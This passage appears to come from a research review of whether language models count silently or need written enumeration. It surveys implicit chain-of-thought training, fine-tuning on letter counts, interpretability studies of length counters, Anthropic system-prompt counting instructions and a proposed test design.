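The transformer that wrote lists had much more to learn from, because each listed character showed which match to find next. The silent transformer had to learn from the total alone which parts of the input mattered. A classifier reading the hidden state at the answer could recover the correct total 99% of the time for the transformer that wrote lists, but only 24% of the time for the silent one. The silent transformer therefore seems to have lacked an exact count, rather than failed to report one.

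Other small transformers do learn to count without writing the items out. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) identifies two strategies that these models use. Which one works depends on factors such as embedding size and the capacity of the feed-forward layers. The 21% therefore reflects this task and training setup as well as the missing list.

Because Shan and colleagues trained two separate transformers, their comparison can't show whether practice at listing improves silent counting. To test that, researchers would have to train a model to write lists and then have it count without them.

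### Taking the written steps away

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes training a model to multiply without writing out the steps. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learned to write the partial products, 48 and 360, before the answer, 408. The researchers then removed the written steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and continued training after each removal. Eventually the model had to give the answer with no written steps.

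With this method, GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps. Trained only on questions and answers, the same model got 29% of four-digit problems right and no seven-digit ones. The model evidently had enough layers to do the calculation without writing it out, but needed the written steps to learn how.

The method has limits. GPT-2 Small could not absorb all the steps for 11-digit numbers. On school mathematics problems, the larger Mistral 7B scored 51% after the steps were removed, compared with 38% when it was trained without steps and 68% when it could write them out.

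The closest result to counting concerns parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study parity when only some of the input bits matter and the model has to discover which ones. Earlier theory shows that ordinary gradient-based training can't learn this from a practical number of examples if it sees only the answers. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn to answer in one pass if training begins with written steps and removes them in stages.

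For eight relevant bits, the steps form a tree:

| Training stage | Results the model can see | Results it must compute internally before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parity of four pairs, then of two groups of four | None |
| 2 | Parity of two groups of four | Parity of four pairs |
| 3 | None | Parity of four pairs, then of two groups of four |

At each stage, one more layer learns to compute one level of the tree. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits, so eight bits need three layers and 64 need six. Blank tokens replace the removed steps, which gives the model room to hold several intermediate results at once.

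A similar tree could count items by adding numbers instead of combining parities. But the proof assumes a simplified transformer whose attention depends only on position, and it fixes the input length and the positions of the relevant bits, so it does not cover lists of varying length.

Neither study tested counting, and no published work appears to have gradually removed the steps from a written count. Xue and colleagues propose a closely related experiment, in which they would train a model to answer their letter task directly, then check whether all letters have equal influence and whether the skill extends to new sequences and lengths. Testing new lengths matters because a model could learn a silent method that works only for the lengths it has practised.

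### Training on letter counts

For letters in words, researchers have tried the simpler approach of training on answers alone. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means that they continued its training on a small set of examples. They gave it 7,790 English words, each with the number of r's it contains, and tested it on 7,790 other words. They also trained separate versions on a's and m's. These are the percentages of wrong counts on the test words:

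| Letter used in training | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Training nearly eliminated errors on the practised letter, even in new words. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. New words probably share many tokens with the training words, so the model could do well by remembering these counts and adding them up. That would be real silent counting, but it would depend on stored facts about particular tokens.

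The benefit carried over unevenly to other letters. Training on r removed most of the errors on m but hardly any of those on a, while training on a helped with both r and m. Conde and colleagues conclude that the model learned, to some extent, to count letters in general. But a fully general procedure learned from r should also have worked for a, just as a person who learns to count r's can count a's.

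The researchers report only overall error rates, so it's unclear whether the model improved as much on words with several copies of a letter as on words with one or none. English words rarely contain more than a few copies of any letter, so the experiment gives no evidence about silent counts of 20 or 50 items.

### Counters that models learn from ordinary text

Models also learn to count some things silently without being trained specifically to count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as source code, emails and court rulings.

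To predict a line break, the model has to compute how long the current line is, how long lines are allowed to be, and whether the next word will fit. Suppose the limit is 40 characters and the line so far is "Four score and seven years ago our". That is 34 characters, and adding a space and "fathers" would make 42, so the line has to end. The researchers wrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the correct breaks with high probability by the third line.

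Tokens differ in length, so the number of tokens doesn't give the number of characters. The model adds up the token lengths, and its early layers represent the running total as a position along a curve in about six dimensions. The researchers showed that the model uses this total to predict line breaks. They could change whether it broke the line by moving the hidden state to a different position on the curve, and when they removed those dimensions, it got worse mainly at predicting line breaks.

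The count is approximate, though. Probes trained on the hidden states after the first layer had a typical error of about five characters. Several attention heads then compare the count with the line width and together give a more precise estimate of the room left.

A related mechanism helps Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, write sentences of a requested length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave it prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." For targets below 11 words, its sentences almost always had the right length. The errors grew slowly for longer targets, and the median error was still below four words for 24-word targets.

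The researchers found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output rises as the sentence nears its target length. To test whether the model uses the stored target, they replaced the hidden states that held it with those for a shorter sentence. At earlier layers, this made the model much more likely to write the final word early. From layer 19 onward it had little effect, as expected if the heads had already retrieved the target.

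The same heads can work with a target the prompt doesn't state. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. Replacing the hidden states at the ends of the first two strings changes the predicted length. The heads' output also has a strong countdown signal near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. This doesn't prove that the model needs the heads in all these cases, but because it uses them for both words and characters, they resemble an abstract counter more than GPT-4o's uneven letter skills do.

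### Why a running length may be easier to learn

Ordinary text gives models a lot of practice at tracking length, because they must predict the break at the end of every wrapped line and the text supplies the right answer. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can learn to predict line breaks. Text much less often contains a long row of identical items followed by their exact number, so models have fewer chances to learn to count them.

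Counting is also easier for a model when the items are its own output, because it produces them in order and doesn't have to find the next one or remember which ones it has counted. It can also choose a shorter ending if it is close to a word limit. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was predicting line breaks in text that the researchers supplied, so these advantages don't explain its counter.

A rough count is also more useful for predicting line breaks than for reporting a total. If the next word would exceed the line limit by six characters, a model whose count is off by three can still break the line in the right place, but a model that reports 36 items for a list of 37 is wrong.

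Even a good countdown mechanism may not help a model count a list. The heads in Llama-3.1-70B compare the current position with a length that the model already has or can infer. When a user asks how many items a list contains, the model still has to find the length.

It's also uncertain whether models count their own output more accurately. Llama-3.1-70B begins to miss its target sentence length at about 11 words, while Dai and Fan put its counting capacity for identical items at 16. The tasks are hard to compare, since a sentence also has to make sense and end in the right word. But these figures are no evidence that the model can count further when it writes the items itself.

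### The trend across model generations

If models were gradually moving the counting inside, newer ones should be able to count much further without writing items out. There is little sign of this in Dai and Fan's survey, where median capacity rose only 1.6-fold from 2023 to 2026 while context windows grew about 80-fold. The medians combine results with thinking on and off, but this setting makes little difference for the typical model.

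The comparison depends heavily on the starting year, because the 2023 group has only four models. Starting from the 22 models of 2024, the median capacity doubled and the median context window grew about eightfold. The upper quartile of capacity rose more than the median, from 36 items in 2024 to 115 in 2026.

A developer's newer model can count much less far than its older one. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 382 items and Claude Sonnet 5 only 92. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 101, GPT-5.4 reached 208, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 94. DeepSeek's models improved, from 12 items for V3.2 to 36 for V4 Pro. These differences are larger than the usual variation between repeated scans.

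Larger models tend to count identical items further. However, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-break test on open models and reports that size alone does not determine how well they count silently.

Developers may have little reason to train models to count silently, since an ordinary computer program counts letters much more efficiently, as Conde and colleagues point out.

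## What does a counting score show when the model is allowed to write?

When a model lists ten records and correctly answers "ten", it's debatable whether it counted them or only followed a procedure that the written list made easy. The answer depends partly on whether the list is part of what the test is meant to measure.

### Is the page part of the skill?

The best-known argument for treating the page as part of the mind is in *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook of addresses. When Otto looks up a museum's address, they argue, the notebook does the job that memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. By the same reasoning, a model that can count in a trace can count, just as someone who can multiply long numbers on paper can multiply.

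Clark and Chalmers set conditions on which objects count as part of a person's thinking. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. A trace meets the first two conditions whenever the model is free to write, because later forward passes can attend to everything in it. Whether it meets the third has to be tested by experiment. Shan and colleagues' models relied on their lists of records, but many of the failed counts that Dai and Fan read ended in answers that did not follow from the trace. If the answer doesn't depend on the list, the list isn't part of the counting, even on Clark and Chalmers' view.

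People also need a learned aid to count exactly. In *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), Michael Frank and colleagues studied the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. Pirahã adults could match a visible row of spools of thread with the same number of balloons. They made more mistakes when the researchers hid the spools or dropped them one by one into a container. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a technology for remembering exact quantities and comparing them across time and place. It therefore seems unreasonable to expect a model to count without any symbols. However, people who have learned number words can use them silently, so the study gives weaker support for letting a model write while it counts.

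Xue and colleagues, by contrast, regard counting as an elementary operation that models should perform reliably with little extra computation, as they say humans and animals do. But the psychological research they draw on is mostly about weighing a stream of evidence, which requires only a sense of which side is ahead. They ran no human comparison, and a person who saw 22 A's and 18 B's one at a time might well have to keep a deliberate tally. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* assumes nearly the opposite. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, it treats counting the letters in a word as a standard example of slow, effortful thinking.

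Dai and Fan also want to measure a capacity that writing can't replace, which they call task modeling: keeping a running summary that depends on every step so far and that no single token in the context records. They hypothesize that the model does this without writing, and that a written trace takes its place whenever the model can write down its current state and find it again. But their counting scores don't isolate this capacity, because they tested many models with thinking on, including the one that set the record of 627 items.

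For long rows of identical items, the two positions lead to much the same conclusion about the typical model, because it fails at about the same length whether or not it can write. The positions differ on distinct items, where a model may count twenty records correctly in writing but miscount them without it. Both scores are useful in that case, since someone chatting with a model can let it write, while a program that accepts only a number gets the silent count.

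### Response-process evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, uses the term "evidence based on response processes" for evidence of how people reach their answers. It is one of several kinds of evidence for validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores. For example, if a test is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, its designers should check that students are reasoning about the problems and not applying a memorized algorithm that happens to fit them.

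Testers can collect such evidence by asking students how they solved a problem, timing their responses or tracking their eye movements. The rough equivalents for a language model are its reasoning trace, the number of tokens it generates and its attention. Researchers can also edit a model's hidden states, which they can't do with a student. None of the three rough equivalents is enough alone, since a model can describe a method it didn't use and attend to a token that doesn't affect the answer.

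Giving the model a second task is another way to study how it produces its answer. Dai and Fan had two models count a row while working on another problem, and scanned each condition five times. Claude Sonnet 5's capacity fell to 67% of its usual level when it also had to follow a chain of pointers. With control tasks of similar length, both models' capacities were 90 to 103% of their usual levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity fell to 81% when the second task was a rule for recolouring a grid, but this was not clearly different from its result with a control task.

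The pointer result suggests that counting and following the chain compete for something in Claude Sonnet 5, but it doesn't show what. The evidence also comes from one kind of extra task in one model. Still, the experiment tests what else the model can do while it counts, which a single accuracy score doesn't measure.

### Where models spell the words

The best response-process evidence on letter counting comes from a preliminary experiment in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. The paper is mainly about how web design influences AI shopping agents, but the researchers first needed to check that turning thinking on changed how the models worked. They asked six models each of five letter-counting questions 100 times with thinking on and 100 times with it off, 6,000 calls in all. The models had no system prompt, browser or tools.

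The researchers then checked whether each reply spelled out the word or marked its letters one by one. A sentence such as "I will go through each letter" didn't qualify unless the model actually did so. They used both a pattern-matching program and a panel of three language models to label the text, and the two methods agreed on 99.8% of the visible answers. These are the percentages of correct answers and of replies in which the model worked through the letters:

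| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Letters in visible answer, thinking off | Letters in trace, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 100 | 5.2 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.6 | 96.0 | 0.4 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6 | 100 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0 | 100 | 67.8 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

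With thinking off, the Claude models usually spelled out the words in their visible answers, although their accuracy alone would suggest that they could count letters silently and gained nothing from writing. The OpenAI models rarely spelled words out in their answers. Most of their letter-by-letter work appeared only in the trace, so with thinking off they counted mostly silently.

The paper describes an almost perfect inverse relationship between how often a model spelled words out with thinking off and how much it gained from thinking. That claim is too strong for a sample of six models from three companies. With thinking off, GPT-5.4 spelled words out far less often than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, yet it gained slightly less from thinking.

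GPT-5.4 also sometimes counted letters without writing them out. With thinking off, it correctly counted five b's in the invented word "baspbebbby" in 90 of 100 replies. It spelled out words in only about 26 of its 500 replies to all five questions, so at least about 64 of the 90 correct answers came without visible spelling. But it never correctly counted the w's in "waspbewwy", which has only three. Asking each question 100 times shows how consistently the model answers it, but five questions are too few to show how well it counts letters in new words.

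### Leaks between the conditions

When a model writes in the silent condition, the measured benefit of writing shrinks. Suppose silent counts are right with probability S and written counts with probability W. If a random fraction λ of the replies in the silent condition contain written counts, the accuracy there is (1 − λ)S + λW, and the measured gain is

W − [(1 − λ)S + λW] = (1 − λ)(W − S)

If silent counts are right 30% of the time and written ones 90%, the true gain from writing is 60 points. If half of the supposedly silent replies contain written counts, the measured gain is only 30 points. The measured gain also shrinks if the model skips the writing in the thinking condition.

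In Dai and Fan's scans, only about 3% of replies counted or explained step by step against instructions, but replies that break the format are concentrated in certain models and at lengths beyond those models' capacity. Written counting can therefore enter the silent condition where silent counting is weakest, so the comparison understates the gain from writing by more than the average rate suggests.

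The switch for thinking mode can also fail, so Dai and Fan excluded 13 of their 90 pairs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B used about 3,500 tokens per question in both settings. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini used more tokens with thinking supposedly off (1,623) than with it on (1,182). Qwen3 Coder Plus used two tokens per question in both settings, so it didn't think in either.

Whether a request to turn thinking off works can depend on the company that runs the model. The provider that Dai and Fan used for Qwen3-14B ignored the request, but in Shan and colleagues' tests the same model scored 63 points higher with thinking on than with it off.

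The requested answer format can also prompt a model to write. When Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a bare integer, it gave one in 159 of 160 replies. When they asked for the number in English words, it gave only the words in 40 of 160 replies. In the rest, it wrote a sentence giving the number in digits before putting it into words. A test of how well the model writes number words would thus partly measure how well it converts digits to words.

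Testers may not know which model they are measuring. Dai and Fan scanned eight differently named Claude models from a reseller. All eight had capacities of 460 to 480 and made nearly the same mistakes, whereas the genuine models' capacities ranged from 92 to 622. The reseller confirmed that one model, running inside a coding agent, had answered under all eight names. A coding agent may have instructions and tools that a tester can't see, and a model that can run code can count a row without reading it item by item.

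### System prompts that order enumeration

For a time, Anthropic told its models to count in writing through their system prompts, the text that a company places before a conversation to guide the model, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic publishes the prompts for the Claude website and apps in *System Prompts*. In the prompts of October 22 and November 22, 2024, Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it could count words, letters and characters accurately only if it "writes a number tag after each requested item explicitly". Anthropic asked the model to do this for small counts. For a large amount of text, the model was to tell the user that it could estimate the number but would have to copy out each item to avoid errors.

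The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dated February 24, 2025, kept the method but dropped the explanation and the separate rule for long texts. It instructed the model to count explicitly "by assigning a number to each" and to answer only after it had done so.

These instructions affect what a correct answer shows. A child who counts out five objects without being told to count has recognized that counting is the way to get five. If Claude made a numbered list on the website in late 2024, it may have done so only because the system prompt told it to. In that case, a correct answer would show that Claude could carry out the procedure, but not that it knew when to use it.

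The prompts did not apply to Claude's programming interface, which developers use to send questions directly to the model. The same model could therefore behave differently on the website and through the interface, so a website user's anecdote is poor evidence about a score that a researcher measured through the interface.

*Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) reports that the Claude 4 prompt no longer included the counting instruction, and that Claude still answered correctly when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". It infers that Anthropic had trained the new model to count step by step, making the instruction unnecessary. One correct answer to a famous question can't establish that, since the model could have memorized the answer.

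The letter-counting experiment gives better support for the role of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no system prompt but usually spelled out the words anyway, including with thinking off, so the habit must have come from their training. It could be a general preference for showing work, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would also list items when a count is hard but the question doesn't look like a familiar letter puzzle.

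### A test that separates the explanations

A better test would give one model the same items under several conditions that allow different kinds of writing:

| Condition | What the model may write | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Only the total | How well it counts in one step |
| Filler | Unrelated text as long as a list, then the total | Whether extra forward passes help by themselves |
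| Plain list | The items without numbers | Whether separating the items helps |
| Numbered list | The items with a running count | Whether a written tally adds anything |
| Free choice | Anything it likes | Whether it chooses to enumerate |

Code tools should be off in all five conditions, as tools were in Dai and Fan's main survey. A separate condition could allow code, but a correct answer there would mainly show that the model can write or call a counting program.

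The researchers should also check what the model did in each condition. For an open-weight model, they can calculate the probability of each possible total before the model writes anything, so it has no chance to enumerate. For a closed model, they can separate out the replies that contain written work and report a range. Suppose a model is told to answer without writing out its count, and of 100 replies, 70 are silent and correct, 10 are silent and wrong, and 20 contain written counts. Its silent accuracy is then between 70%, if all 20 written replies are scored as wrong, and 90%, if they are all scored as correct.

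That range is too wide to be useful when most replies contain written work, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did in one of Dai and Fan's tests. Its silent accuracy there could be almost anything, so it's better to report that its ability to count silently is unknown than to score the replies with written work as counting errors.

The items should include rows of identical symbols and lists of distinct words, matched in length. The effect of anchors is then the difference between two gains:

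D = (W_distinct − S_distinct) − (W_identical − S_identical)

where W is accuracy with a written list and S is silent accuracy. If writing raises accuracy from 20 to 95% on distinct items and from 50 to 55% on identical ones, D is 70 points. The lengths have to be hard enough for silent counting to leave room for improvement. Otherwise, a model that already counts short identical rows perfectly would seem to benefit from writing only when the items are distinct.

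Each kind of item should appear with several symbols, delimiters and lengths, including lengths at which the model's silent count fails. Invented words are useful for letter counting because the model can't have memorized the answers. Some lists should also mix the target with other items, so that the model can't infer the count from the total length. Dai and Fan did this in a related task by scattering a target digit among runs of other digits whose number and lengths varied widely.

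Finally, the researchers should edit the written lists, for example by changing a number or deleting an item before the model answers. They could also supply a correct tally, as Xue and colleagues propose, with uninformative text of the same length as a control. This would separate the benefit of the tally from that of having more text. If a supplied tally helped as much as the model's own list, the model could evidently use a count it had not made. Changing the supplied tally would show whether the model checks it against the items or repeats it.

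Someone who considers writing items out part of the skill could look at the scores when the model writes and at whether its answers follow its lists, while others could look at the scores when it answers without writing. Both would have to accept failures on new symbols or longer rows as limits on how general the skill is.

### Does the score predict anything else?

Under the *Standards*, testers can also look for evidence in how a score relates to other variables. Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with many public measures of AI performance, including METR's time horizon. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's horizon from how well it completes tasks of different lengths. The horizon is roughly the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model can complete half the time.

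Across 24 models, counting capacity and time horizon had a rank correlation of 0.83. Better models may simply do better on both, so Dai and Fan controlled for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The partial correlation is

r(C,H given E) = (r_CH − r_CE r_HE) / √[(1 − r_CE²)(1 − r_HE²)]

where C is counting capacity, H is time horizon and E is the index. The result was 0.74, so among models of similar general ability, those that count further also tend to complete longer tasks. Two other benchmarks, Balrog and WeirdML, had similarly high correlations with counting capacity at first, but these fell to 0.07 and 0.30 after the same adjustment.

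The relation is unlikely to be due only to chance, because it remained statistically significant after Dai and Fan corrected for having screened 66 benchmarks. But 24 models is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.87. Without the six Anthropic models, the partial correlation falls to 0.65. Model size could also explain some of the relation, since larger models tend to count further and most of the companies don't publish their models' sizes.

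A model's counting capacity may not help much in predicting its horizon. When Dai and Fan predicted the horizons of models from companies they had left out of the fitting, adding capacity to the general index raised the share of variance explained from 81% to 90%, but the 95% interval for the improvement runs from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 30.

Over four releases of Claude Opus, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the METR time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed around 600. Capacity fell sharply in later releases, but Dai and Fan had no METR data for them. If those models' horizons turn out to be even longer, exact counting can't be a strict requirement for long tasks.

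The correlation also doesn't show whether silent or written counting is more relevant. For models tested both ways, Dai and Fan used the higher capacity. Using the capacity that matched METR's thinking setting gave almost the same partial correlation, 0.75. This is unsurprising because thinking rarely changes the capacity much.

Dai and Fan suggest that an agent's silent capacity might limit how many written notes it can use, because the agent still has to read and combine them in one pass at each step. They propose testing this by varying the size of the log.
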